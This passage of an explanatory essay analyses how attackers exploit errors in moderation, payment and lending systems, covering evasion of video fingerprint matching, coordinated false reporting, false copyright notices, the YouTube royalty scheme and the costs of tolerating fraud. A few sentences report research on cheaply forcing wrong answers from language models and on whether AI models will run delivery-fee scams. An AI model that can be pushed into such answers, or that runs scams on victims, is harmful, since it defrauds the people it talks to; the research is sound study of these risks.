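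Suppose a fingerprint has 64 binary digits, and the platform blocks any upload whose fingerprint differs from the banned video's in ten digits or fewer. Someone adds a border and a caption, which changes 18 digits, so the new version gets through. The platform could raise the limit to 20, but it would then sometimes block unrelated videos whose fingerprints are similar by chance.

| Largest difference that counts as a match | Chance that an unrelated video matches | Wrongly blocked per million uploads |
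| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 digits | about 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| 20 digits | about 1 in 540 | about 1,800 |

The figures are based on the assumption that unrelated videos have random fingerprints. Real videos are more alike than that, so the platform would probably block more of them by mistake than the figures indicate. It would also risk blocking news reports that show a few harmless seconds of the original.

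When an altered version of banned content gets through, anyone can exploit the same error by uploading copies. The platform can block that version by adding its fingerprint to the blocklist, but uploaders can then alter the content again. If people upload a version 500 times an hour and moderators take four hours to find it, 2,000 copies get through. An uploader who makes a new version every few hours can stay ahead of the moderators for as long as the effort seems worthwhile.

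Sharing fingerprints between platforms shortens this window. When one platform finds a new version, the others can block it without discovering it themselves. This helps most when people post the same file on many sites, and much less when they keep making new versions.

A shared list can also spread mistakes. If one platform adds the fingerprint of a lawful news report, every platform that relies on the list may block the report. A longer list also causes more wrongful blocks. With 10,000 fingerprints and a limit of ten digits, the platform in the example would wrongly block about 100 uploads per million instead of 0.01. If all the platforms compute fingerprints the same way, an alteration that defeats the method on one will probably work on the rest.

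The share of copies blocked is a poor measure of how well a platform has contained a video of a killing. A platform that blocks 95% of a million uploads still lets 50,000 through, and a single copy can reach a large audience or be used to make the next version. A lender can recover from a few bad loans, but a platform can't undo people's exposure to the video.

### Were these systemic failures?

The scam ads got through because of several weaknesses, including the protected accounts, the repeated flags and the gaps in the rules. The protected accounts are the best candidate for a single flaw that many advertisers exploited. They meet the first two conditions for a systemic failure, but Meta's advertising business as a whole kept working. Even by the 10.1% estimate, most of its revenue came from permitted ads, and honest businesses could still reach their customers.

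Meta's vetting of new Chinese advertising agencies came close to failing, though these agencies were only a small part of its business. After Meta lifted a freeze on verifying them, the newly verified agencies brought in advertising worth $240 million a year, half of which broke Meta's safety rules. Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024.

Meta gets paid for the scam ads it shows, so its advertising system can keep running while users lose large amounts of money. Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act includes that kind of harm, and the Commission doesn't have to show that the platform has broken down.

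The altered Christchurch videos also meet the first two conditions, since people exploited the same weakness in matching for many uploads. The platforms failed to keep the video from the public, which was their most urgent moderation task at the time. But they went on hosting and moderating everything else, so under the stricter definition the failure was serious but not systemic.

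## Can attackers make a system punish innocent people?

Most of the attackers described so far wanted a system to miss something, such as a false loan application or a scam advertisement. An attacker can also try to cause a false alarm against someone else, so that a platform removes a rival's page, bans a critic or pays a musician's income to the wrong person. The attacker supplies the evidence that triggers the punishment, and the target then has to show that the punishment was a mistake.

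### How a false alarm becomes a weapon

Suppose that 1% of the posts on an invented platform break its rules, and that users are five times as likely to report one of these posts as an innocent one. The software therefore multiplies the odds that a post breaks the rules by five for every report. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after k reports the software puts the probability at

5^k / (5^k + 99).

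| Reports | Calculated probability that the post breaks the rules |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 6 | 99.4% |

If the platform removes posts at a probability of 95%, five reports are enough. But the formula assumes that the reports are independent. Five reports from one person with five accounts provide no more evidence than one report. If that person is lying, the reports provide no evidence, and the true probability is still 1%.

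A higher threshold protects people from ordinary mistakes, but it is a weak defence against someone who can fake the evidence. If the platform raised its threshold to 99%, the attacker would need to send only one more report. The platform would also leave up posts that five honest users had reported, even though 97% of those posts break the rules.

The harm to the targets also depends on how long the mistake lasts:

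loss = wrongful suspensions × days until reversal × income lost per day.

A shop that earns $200 a day through its account loses $200 if the platform restores the account the next day, but $13,000 if that takes 65 days. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms, took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its decisions don't bind the platforms.

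### Coordinated reporting

Meta (2021) said it would remove any network whose members work together to get Meta to wrongly take down an account or post. It had removed one in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. The members sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints about their targets, according to a passage from Meta reproduced by the online repository Hack Liberty. Most of the complaints came from authentic accounts and duplicates of them. Many members also ran fake accounts that posed as the target, then reported the real account as the fake.

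Those numbers measure the network's effort but not its success rate. The network mainly targeted Meta's trust in complainants, since a complaint from a real person's account looks like any other. The impersonation trick also tests whether the classifier or reviewer can tell two nearly identical accounts apart.

Meta found a similar operation in Bolivia, linked to the government and the Movimiento al Socialismo party. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes it as using fake accounts and mass reporting to try to suppress opposition figures. A government can assign staff to this work and doesn't need to profit from it, so the cost of an attack deters it less than it would a fraudster.

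### Bans for sale

Other attackers get people banned for money. One seller told Vice that a single false impersonation complaint, sent from a verified Instagram account, was enough to get a target banned. A listing for a similar service advertised bans on accounts with up to 99,000 followers. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, but Meta has described something similar in court.

According to Court Watch, Meta sued a man named Qibaa, alleging that he used fake reports to get people's Instagram accounts banned. Instagram disabled accounts on the day he reported them and reinstated some the same day. These are allegations, though Meta had little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. The main flaw was again that the system trusted the person making the report. Slow appeals were not the problem in the cases where Instagram restored the account within hours.

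Slow appeals matter more to the second half of the business, selling people their accounts back. ProPublica investigated a man known as OBN, who wrote that he had made about $300,000 "just off banning and unbanning pages". ProPublica blamed both Meta's weak customer support and its easily manipulated reporting system. If Meta answered appeals quickly and reliably, few people would pay a stranger to restore an account.

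The classifier may also have contributed to these bans. ProPublica found that these scammers often choose people whose posts come close to nudity, which Meta prohibits. Such accounts probably score near the threshold, so less false evidence is needed to push them over it. Some targets may also have broken the rules, in which case their bans were not strictly false alarms, even though the complaints were malicious.

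A penalty can also be invisible to the person it affects. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* describes users who believed that reports had led Instagram to show their posts to fewer people. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one user's experiment and from a marketing professional who cited a Facebook representative. If the users are right, targets could lose much of their audience without receiving a decision they could appeal.

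### False copyright notices

US copyright law lets rights holders ask a platform to remove infringing material. A platform that removes it promptly is generally protected from lawsuits over it. In terms of the cost formula in the first section, a missed case could get the platform sued, while a false alarm mostly harms the page's owner. The platform therefore has a strong incentive to believe the complainant.

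Google (2023) sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, for exploiting this system. It alleged that they had sent false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, and suspected them of sending thousands more notices. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Sues Group Over Fraudulent Copyright Takedown Requests* (2023), they used 65 Gmail accounts and posed as large companies, celebrities and famous brands. In one notice about a T-shirt, the sender posed as Amazon. Many of the targets were T-shirt shops, and Google's lawyers said the senders were attacking their own competitors.

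TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright, reports in *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* that Google later won the case and that it has processed more than 9 billion takedown requests. The false notices in the lawsuit are roughly one in 77,000 of these. Google could make very few errors on copyright notices overall and still remove a large part of one small industry from its search results.

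Lex Lumina, the law firm that filed the suit for Google, says the notices led to the removal of over 100,000 businesses' websites and cost millions of dollars. The number of businesses is probably too high, because the complaint counts web addresses, and a single shop can have hundreds of them, one for each shirt it sells.

People can use the same weakness to hide criticism. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) reproduces a notice claiming that the organisation's article about a company called Mogul Press had copied every text and image from another website. The sender called itself LMG Media Group, which Tax Policy Associates believes doesn't exist, and an identical notice arrived under another name. Tax Policy Associates says Google accepts notices without checking whether the sender exists.

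This attack can work even when no classifier makes an error. Google could catch some false notices by comparing the reported page with the supposed original, but the sender can copy the target's text onto a new site and claim to have written it first. To detect that, Google would need to know who published first or who the complainant is.

### The YouTube royalty scheme

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with a library of music and other works. When it finds a match, the registered owner can collect the video's advertising income. Jose Teran and Webster Batista registered themselves as the owners of more than 50,000 songs that weren't theirs and received about $23.4 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *MediaMuv L.L.C. principal guilty of stealing millions in music royalties*.

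The matching software apparently recognized the songs correctly and sent the money to the owner on record, but the record was false. More accurate software would have found more videos that used the songs and earned the two men more money.

The flaw was in how YouTube decided whom to trust. The men's company, MediaMuv, was not a direct member of Content ID but gained access through a third-party firm that YouTube trusted, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*. The men supported their claims with forged documents and ran the scheme for almost four years, TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam* reports.

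Much of the loss occurred because the scheme ran for so long. The men earned about $470 per song and averaged $16,000 a day in total, so they would have made less than half a million dollars if someone had stopped them after a month. But a musician who has never received royalties from YouTube may not notice that someone else is collecting them, whereas someone whose account disappears finds out at once.

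TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports that hundreds of artists came forward after the criminal case, and that the court ordered the men to pay $3.3 million in restitution. That is about 14% of what they took. Appeals were of little use to artists who didn't know their money was being taken.

### How often platforms punish people by mistake

Platforms publish figures on wrongful removals, but the figures don't separate mistakes caused by attackers from ordinary ones. In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). At the lower rate, two million removals a day would include 200,000 mistakes. The estimate excluded Meta's action against large spam attacks.

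In December 2025, Meta began to publish its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It also reports that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. People posted hundreds of billions of items in the quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. This rate is also an average, so it is a poor guide to the risk for an activist whom a whole network is reporting.

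Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges that adversarial attacks can temporarily increase the number of wrongful removals. It also reports that Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Overall precision therefore mostly reflects how well Meta recognizes spam. Both measures count pieces of content, whereas the paid services mostly target whole accounts.

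Under the Digital Services Act, people in the EU can appeal moderation decisions first to the platform and then to an independent body. The table combines appeal figures from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, and Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tallies the largest platforms' own reports.

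| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Cases | Decided against the platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The platform itself | First two years of the act | 165 million | 30% |
| The platform itself | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Independent bodies (Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Independent bodies (all very large platforms) | Second half of 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
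| Appeals Centre Europe, when it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

None of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people appeal only a small share of decisions, presumably the ones they think are wrong. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists about 3.8 billion moderation decisions in six months, compared with tens of millions of appeals.

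The 85% is especially misleading because much of it may reflect missing evidence rather than bad moderation. When a platform doesn't hand over the disputed content, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default, and 72% of its decisions were defaults. If these are included, it decided 88% of cases against the platforms, which is close to Maynard's figure.

Reversal rates also vary widely between platforms. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users complained about, and YouTube reversed 9.6%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, admit fewer of them or receive more unfounded complaints. Google Search, the main service involved in the false copyright notices, recorded 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how many succeeded.

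People who lose a whole account have the hardest time appealing. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those suspensions. In nearly all the other cases it decided, the user won by default, but the platform didn't have to restore the account.

### What happened when Meta demanded more confidence

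In January 2025, Meta announced changes intended to reduce wrongful removals. It turned off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the thresholds of others. In some cases, it required several reviews before a removal. It would also rely more on user reports before acting on less serious violations.

Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Social Media Today objected that a platform will always make fewer mistakes if it removes less. For example, a platform that makes 15 mistakes in every 100 removals could halve its mistakes by removing half as much, without becoming more accurate.

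Precision is a better test because it accounts for the number of removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. Those figures are higher than the 80–90% implied by the December 2024 estimate, but that estimate excluded large spam attacks, so they may not be comparable.

Failures to remove content that breaks the rules are harder to track. Meta measures them by prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to such content. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content changed more.

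| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

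The figures for late 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but the higher threshold can't account for all of that, because Meta changed how it labelled the samples partway through. The trade-off was real, though its size is uncertain. The clearest evidence is from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta said that graphic content had increased because of its changes to reduce mistakes, and then took further measures to limit the increase.

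Meta can sometimes reduce one of the two errors without increasing the other. In the first half of 2026, it used large language models to find nudity that its older systems had missed on Facebook. The prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while overall precision stayed at about 91%. That precision figure is an average across all kinds of content, so it could hide a change in how often Meta wrongly removed harmless pictures.

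Decisions about fraud show why moving a threshold can't satisfy everyone. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 19 of 33 cases where they had removed content as a scam, and in 36 of 45 where they had left up content reported as a scam. These are small groups of contested cases, but they suggest that platforms were removing legitimate content and leaving scams up under the same policy.

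It is unclear whether Meta's changes made false reporting easier or harder. The higher thresholds and extra reviews should protect targets. But if Meta looks at less serious violations only after someone reports them, groups that send false reports have more influence over what it examines. Meta's published mistake rates don't distinguish between these effects.

### The rule against unfounded notices

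Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints, and then to stop processing their submissions for a reasonable time. A notice reports content as illegal, while a complaint contests a platform's decision. The platform must judge each case individually and consider both the number of unfounded submissions and their share of the total, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

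Platforms have used the rule, but hardly ever against false accusers. Maynard counted 438 suspensions for unfounded notices, which report content, across all the very large platforms in the second half of 2025. In the same period, the platforms imposed nearly 3,800 times as many suspensions for unfounded complaints, which contest platforms' decisions. Of these 1,654,304 suspensions, about 92% were on YouTube.

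Some of that imbalance may be justified. Spammers can file appeals automatically, and some complaints come from people who want content removed, not restored. Platforms can also punish false reporters under their own rules, as Meta did in Vietnam, and those cases may not appear in the count.

The rule is also poorly suited to coordinated reporting. It covers notices about illegal content, but according to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, so many malicious reports on Instagram probably fall outside the rule. False copyright notices fall within it, but a sender with 65 accounts can spread them across the accounts so that none looks like a frequent offender. A platform would first have to connect the accounts, and it could then simply remove them all.

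### Did any of these systems stop working?

The royalty scheme and the false copyright notices each exploited one flaw in many decisions. YouTube and Google accepted thousands of claims from people who had no right to make them. The artists and shop owners lost heavily, but Content ID kept paying other musicians and Google's search engine kept working for almost everyone, so neither case meets the third condition for a systemic failure.

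Coordinated reporting is harder to judge because it aims to make a platform fail for a few chosen people. Facebook could work normally for millions of Vietnamese users while government critics kept losing their accounts. If a network silenced most of a country's opposition just before an election, the platform would arguably have failed as a place for public debate. The operations in Vietnam and Bolivia had that kind of aim, but the number of complaints doesn't show that they came close to achieving it.

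Independent review of suspended accounts in Europe came closer to failing, because platforms supplied the evidence in fewer than 3% of eligible cases. No attacker caused this, but it helps anyone who gets an innocent person banned, since an outsider is unlikely to examine the evidence.

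## When is it reasonable to tolerate the errors?

Stricter checks would stop many of the attacks described so far, but they would also cost money and turn away honest people, so it may be reasonable to tolerate some fraud.

### Why some fraud is worth accepting

In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, Patrick McKenzie, a former employee of the payments company Stripe who still advises it, argues that a business should treat fraud as an expense, like rent or advertising. In *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, he traces the idea to Dan Davies's book *Lying for Money*. Davies points out that an economy has to check some things but can't check everything, so its choice of how much to check determines how much fraud there will be.

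McKenzie's main example is a thief who buys something online with a stolen card. In the United States, the cardholder rarely pays for this. The card's bank refunds them and recovers the money from the shop's payment processor, which takes it from the shop. So the shop, which decides how strictly to check its orders, also bears most of the losses.

How much fraud a business should accept depends on its profit margin. Suppose a software company and a console shop each receive a $100 order. The software costs $10 to supply and the console costs $95. The software company loses $90 if it refuses an honest customer, but only $10 if it fulfils a fraudulent order. By Elkan's formula, it should refuse the order only if the probability of fraud is above 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. For the console shop, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 95) = 5%. A $15 fee for each disputed payment would lower the thresholds to about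 78% and 4%. This fits McKenzie's observation that businesses with high margins accept much more fraud, while console sellers may hold every first order until they have spoken to the customer.

Checks also put off honest customers. According to McKenzie, removing fields from a checkout form nearly always increases the share of visitors who buy. If asking for a billing address prevents $1,000 of fraud a month but loses $3,000 of profit from people who give up, the shop makes more money by not asking. He applies the same reasoning to taxes and benefits, where strict rules can exclude people who are entitled to help.

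The best amount of fraud is therefore above zero, but the current amount isn't necessarily the best one. Complex Systems' *Picking Uncle Sam's pockets, with Jetson Leder-Luis*, an interview with an economist who studies fraud against the US government, accepts the general principle but suggests that fairly ordinary work could save tens of billions of dollars. For example, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, paid many fraudulent claims for taking dialysis patients to their appointments. McKenzie's *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes* cites research that criminal prosecutions reduced this fraud by about 20%, while requiring advance approval reduced it by 68%. Unless the approvals cost more than they saved or kept many patients from treatment, Medicare had been tolerating too much fraud.

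### When someone else bears the loss

The shop has good reason to find the right balance because it pays for its own mistakes. McKenzie concedes that other organizations can spend "other people's risk budgets" and sees a role for regulation in those cases.

Bank transfers are an example. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks that own Zelle, a payment network. In 2023, when customers were tricked into paying a scammer, these banks reimbursed them only 12% of the time.

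Suppose stopping an honest transfer of $1,000 costs a bank $20 in staff time and goodwill. A bank that refunds every victim should stop the transfer if the probability of a scam is above 20 / 1,020, or about 2%. A bank that refunds 12% of victims loses only $120 per scam on average, so its threshold is 20 / 140, or about 14%. Each bank is minimizing its own costs correctly, but the second lets through every transfer with a scam probability between 2% and 14%, and its customers bear most of the resulting losses.

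McKenzie also defends tolerating the fraud in pandemic lending, where taxpayers bore the loss. He thinks the US government knowingly chose speed over the usual safeguards and was right to do so. If identity checks would have taken 12 weeks to set up and people needed their pay in the first week, it made sense to go ahead without the checks.

An elected government can legitimately decide to risk public money in an emergency, so tolerating errors isn't necessarily unreasonable just because taxpayers pay for them. But McKenzie's defence is much weaker for the loans made in 2021, and it doesn't justify leaving the checks to lenders that earned fees on fraudulent loans.

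### Attackers also pay for their failures

Attackers never use most of the weaknesses open to them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) argues that most internet users come to no harm in a given year, despite careless security, because an attack on large numbers of people has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

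Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, put this into a formula. Let d be the share of people who would yield money if attacked, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of attacking someone who yields nothing. Attacking everybody pays only if

d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people are potential victims, attacking everyone is profitable only when the gain from a successful attack is more than 99 times the cost of a failed one. Otherwise, the attacker must choose targets and will have false positives and false negatives, just as a fraud detector does.

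The table shows results for an attacker who, given one potential victim and one other person, can tell which is which 90% of the time. The first row gives Herley's own figures, and the others follow from his formulas.

| Potential victims per 1,000 people | Gain divided by cost | People attacked per 1,000 | Actual victims per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9 | 246 | 82 |
| 10 | 9 | 16 | 3.4 |
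| 10 | 90 | 175 | 8.0 |

When potential victims become ten times rarer, the number of actual victims falls by a factor of 24, because the less promising targets are no longer worth attacking.

Herley uses this to explain why so many scam emails tell an absurd story about Nigerian riches. Sending the email is almost free, but handling each reply takes hours. A story that puts off everyone except the most gullible saves the scammer from wasting time on people who won't pay. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Inexperienced scammers may just be copying a familiar, easy format. The formula doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

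However, under this formula, lenders are less protected than internet users. Once an attacker finds an application that a lender's software always accepts, d is close to 1 for the next copy, so almost any gain makes submitting it worthwhile. Potential losses from failed attempts therefore discourage people from searching for a reusable error, but not from using one they have found.

Attackers still have to spend resources each time they get money out. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need money mules to turn those transfers into irreversible payments. Each mule is useful only once or twice. If the attacker in the earlier lender example needed a new mule for every two loans, 6,000 loans would take 3,000 mules.

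### Has AI made attacks cheaper?

If an attempt becomes ten times cheaper and nothing else changes, the attacker tries 11 times as many people and finds more than twice as many victims (last row of the table). Tolerating errors because attacks are expensive is therefore risky if AI is making attacks cheap.

Few studies have directly measured what these attacks cost. In the *JevBreak* experiments, forcing a wrong answer from a language model cost two cents or less, but those were laboratory attacks that didn't have to collect any money. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) examines whether AI models will run a scam in which a buyer pays a delivery fee for goods that never arrive. The scammer has to pay for the computing used in each conversation, so the scam makes money only if computing is very cheap, the victims are well chosen or the payoff is high.

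Fake accounts were cheap even before the latest AI models. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses prices from an earlier study of Google accounts, including 14 cents for a phone verification code and about half a cent for an email address and a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out software) together. An account with its own code costs about 14.6 cents. If five accounts share one SIM card, each costs between 3.4 and 9 cents. A rule that allows several accounts per phone number makes an attack much cheaper, with or without AI.

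*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a ransomware gang that makes 200 attacks a year, succeeds in 6.4% of them and collects $165,000 from each success. On these estimates, an average attempt would bring in about $10,600, so the gang could fail 94% of the time and still profit if each attempt cost less than that. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites FBI figures of about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI and $632 million in victims' losses, but these figures don't measure attackers' costs.

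Claims from companies that sell security products warrant more caution. *Small models, big threats* (2026) relies on one such company, SlashNext, for the claim that generative AI is making business email fraud more common. The paper's own simulation estimates how much computing power such a fraud needs, but it assumes the attacker already has access to the targeted company's email accounts, and gaining that access may be the harder part.

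AI probably reduces the cost of searching for exploitable errors more than the cost of cashing out. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), which models fraud as a business, treats the bank cards, merchant accounts and mules needed to cash out as costs that don't get cheaper with scale. In the lender example, the search cost about $1,000, while exploiting the error 6,000 times cost $3 million. If AI made the search ten times cheaper, the attacker would save only about $900.

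The same saving matters much more for small targets. Suppose an attacker can exploit an error in a local benefit scheme ten times, gaining $50 each time. Looking for the error isn't worthwhile if the search costs $1,000, but it is if the search costs $100. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarizes a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues that makes this argument about software. If AI makes flaws cheap to find, attackers can profit from thousands of little-used programs that weren't worth attacking before. Small lenders and agencies that have not yet been attacked may therefore have the most reason to reconsider the errors they tolerate.

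### Controls outside the model

An attacker who fools a model doesn't always profit from it. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) advise most companies against buying a "robust" model, meaning one that attackers can't easily fool. Such a model can take more than 1,000 times as much computing to train, and it usually makes more mistakes on ordinary cases.

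Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of cases that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust one errs on attacks only as often as on other cases. If all errors cost the same, and ignoring the cost of training, the robust model is better when

z < A × p.

With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

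But they acknowledge that errors don't all cost the same. A lender can often recover some money from an honest borrower who was approved by mistake, while an attacker may have moved it abroad. If an error caused by an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

z < r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p).

The robust model is worth using at 86.3% accuracy when r is 10, and when r is 100 it can be wrong more than half the time and still cost less overall. Ignoring robustness is therefore much harder to justify for loans than for systems where an attack does little more harm than an ordinary mistake.

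Raff and colleagues would rather reduce the number of attacks through cheaper controls, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules, retraining the model regularly and auditing random decisions. They also found few documented malicious attacks on real systems, as opposed to tests done for research. This is somewhat reassuring, although companies have little reason to publicize successful frauds.

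In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe how they were given full access to a company's deployed systems, which had millions of users, and tried to break them. Even with complete knowledge of the software, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so locking them out after several suspicious inputs could make attacks considerably harder.

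Researchers have found that many weaknesses came from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models. One model could pass an invalid input to the next, which would then behave unpredictably. Making each model more accurate didn't fix this. Adding more checks can therefore create new errors as well as catch old ones.

Extra controls help most when they don't depend on the same information as the model. Suppose a lender's model misses 5% of frauds and a phone call to the applicant's employer misses 10%. If the errors are independent, only 0.5% of frauds get past both. But if the lender calls a number from the application form, an attacker who invented the employer can also answer the phone, and the call adds almost no protection.

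Controls must also work quickly. If a lender retrains its model every 90 days, an attacker who starts at a random time has 45 days on average before the next update. At the earlier rate of $2 million a day, the attacker could take $90 million in that time, and the update may not remove the error.

A random audit can be much faster. During that attack, the false applications made up about 7% of the lender's traffic. If staff thoroughly checked 20 random applications a day, they would have about a 75% chance of examining at least one false application on the first day. To recognize it as fraud, they would still need evidence that didn't come from the attacker.

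### Would people make fewer mistakes?

Software errors might be acceptable if the people who would otherwise decide make more of them. A fair comparison would give staff and software the same applications, including forged ones, and then resubmit the forgeries that worked. Few good comparisons of this kind exist, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Trained professionals make errors even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Herley cites figures showing that mammograms find about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy patients. Doctors correctly identify about 81% of patients who need an appendix operation and wrongly operate on about 10.5% of those who don't.

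Minnesota's childcare programme is an example of fraud against a paper-based process. Centres claimed public money using handwritten attendance sheets. McKenzie describes sheets on which a 17-year-old had signed for dozens of parents in the same handwriting. Investigators spent weeks filming entrances and counting children to disprove such records. The state's investigators believed that more than half of the payments to centres were fraudulent, although other officials would count only fraud that had led to a conviction.

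The case shows that a crude forgery can work repeatedly even where no software makes the decision. Centres also paid parents kickbacks to enrol their children, but these bribes went to the people the programme was meant to help, so the case doesn't show how often fraudsters bribe the staff who make decisions.

Whether errors are tolerable may depend mostly on how similar they are. Suppose that on ordinary cases a model misses 5% of frauds and each of 50 clerks misses 10%. An attacker finds a fraudulent application that the model accepts and sends it 1,000 times under different names. The model approves all 1,000, while the clerks approve about 100 if they judge each one independently. But if every clerk works from the same checklist and the application satisfies it, they will approve all 1,000 too.

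Software is also easier to correct after an attack. An operator can test a correction on old cases and apply it to every new decision at once, whereas retraining 50 clerks takes time. Replacing software with people therefore makes the most sense when the people have different information or can make different judgements. Having them repeat the software's checks by hand would add cost and delay but little protection.

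### Four conditions for tolerating errors

An operator who budgets for errors normally calculates

expected loss = number of cases × error rate × cost per error.

This is a sound basis for tolerating errors only if four conditions hold.

Tolerating the errors is reasonable only if the operator bears the loss. Otherwise, the cost in the formula is too low, as it was for the bank that refunded 12% of victims. Regulators can correct this by making the operator compensate victims, though the operator may then become stricter with honest customers.

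The errors must not be strongly correlated. The large lender in the earlier example received 10,000 fraudulent applications a year and missed 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22 if the errors were independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 9,999 × ρ)).

A correlation of only 0.01 between errors raises the standard deviation of the yearly number of missed frauds to about 219. The average is still 500, but a year with 900 missed frauds would no longer be very surprising. The lender would need much larger reserves even though its error rate was the same.

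The error rate must also stay roughly the same when someone attacks the system. The lender can't establish this from the error rate on past cases, so it needs to have people try to deceive the system, and to measure how often a successful attempt works again.

Finally, the operator must detect and stop attacks before they cost more than it can afford to lose. If an attack costs $2 million a day and the lender can absorb an unexpected loss of $10 million, it has five days to do so.

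The table applies these conditions to some of the cases described earlier.

| | Operator bears the loss | Errors mostly separate | Error rate stable under attack | Quick detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen cards in online shops | Mostly | Mostly | Fairly stable over many years | Often within days |
| US pandemic loans | No | No | No | No |
| Scam ads on Meta | Only indirectly | No | Unclear | Often, but removal can be slow |
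| Loans to invented borrowers | Yes | No, if one group runs many | No | No, because the fraud looks like bad debt |

Quick detection can partly make up for correlated errors or an unstable error rate, because it limits how often an attacker can exploit the errors. It helps much less when the operator doesn't bear the loss, as when Meta found prohibited Chinese ads but was reluctant to give up the revenue.

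## Which safeguards limit the damage, and what do they cost?

The attacker in the lender example took $60 million by obtaining 200 loans a day for 30 days. If the lender had limited the attacker to 20 loans a day and blocked the exploit after 10 days, it would have lost $2 million on 200 loans, even with the same model. Smaller first loans would reduce the loss further.

| Safeguards | Loans per day | Days | Size of loan | Loss |
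| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 30 | $10,000 | $60 million |
| Limit on reuse | 20 | 30 | $10,000 | $6 million |
| Limit on reuse, faster discovery | 20 | 10 | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Limit on reuse, faster discovery, small first loans | 20 | 10 | $2,000 | $400,000 |

In the last row, the attacker still makes a profit of about $299,000 after spending $1,000 on the search and $500 on each loan. The lender can easily survive such an attack, but attackers still have an incentive to try it.

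### Limiting how often an error works

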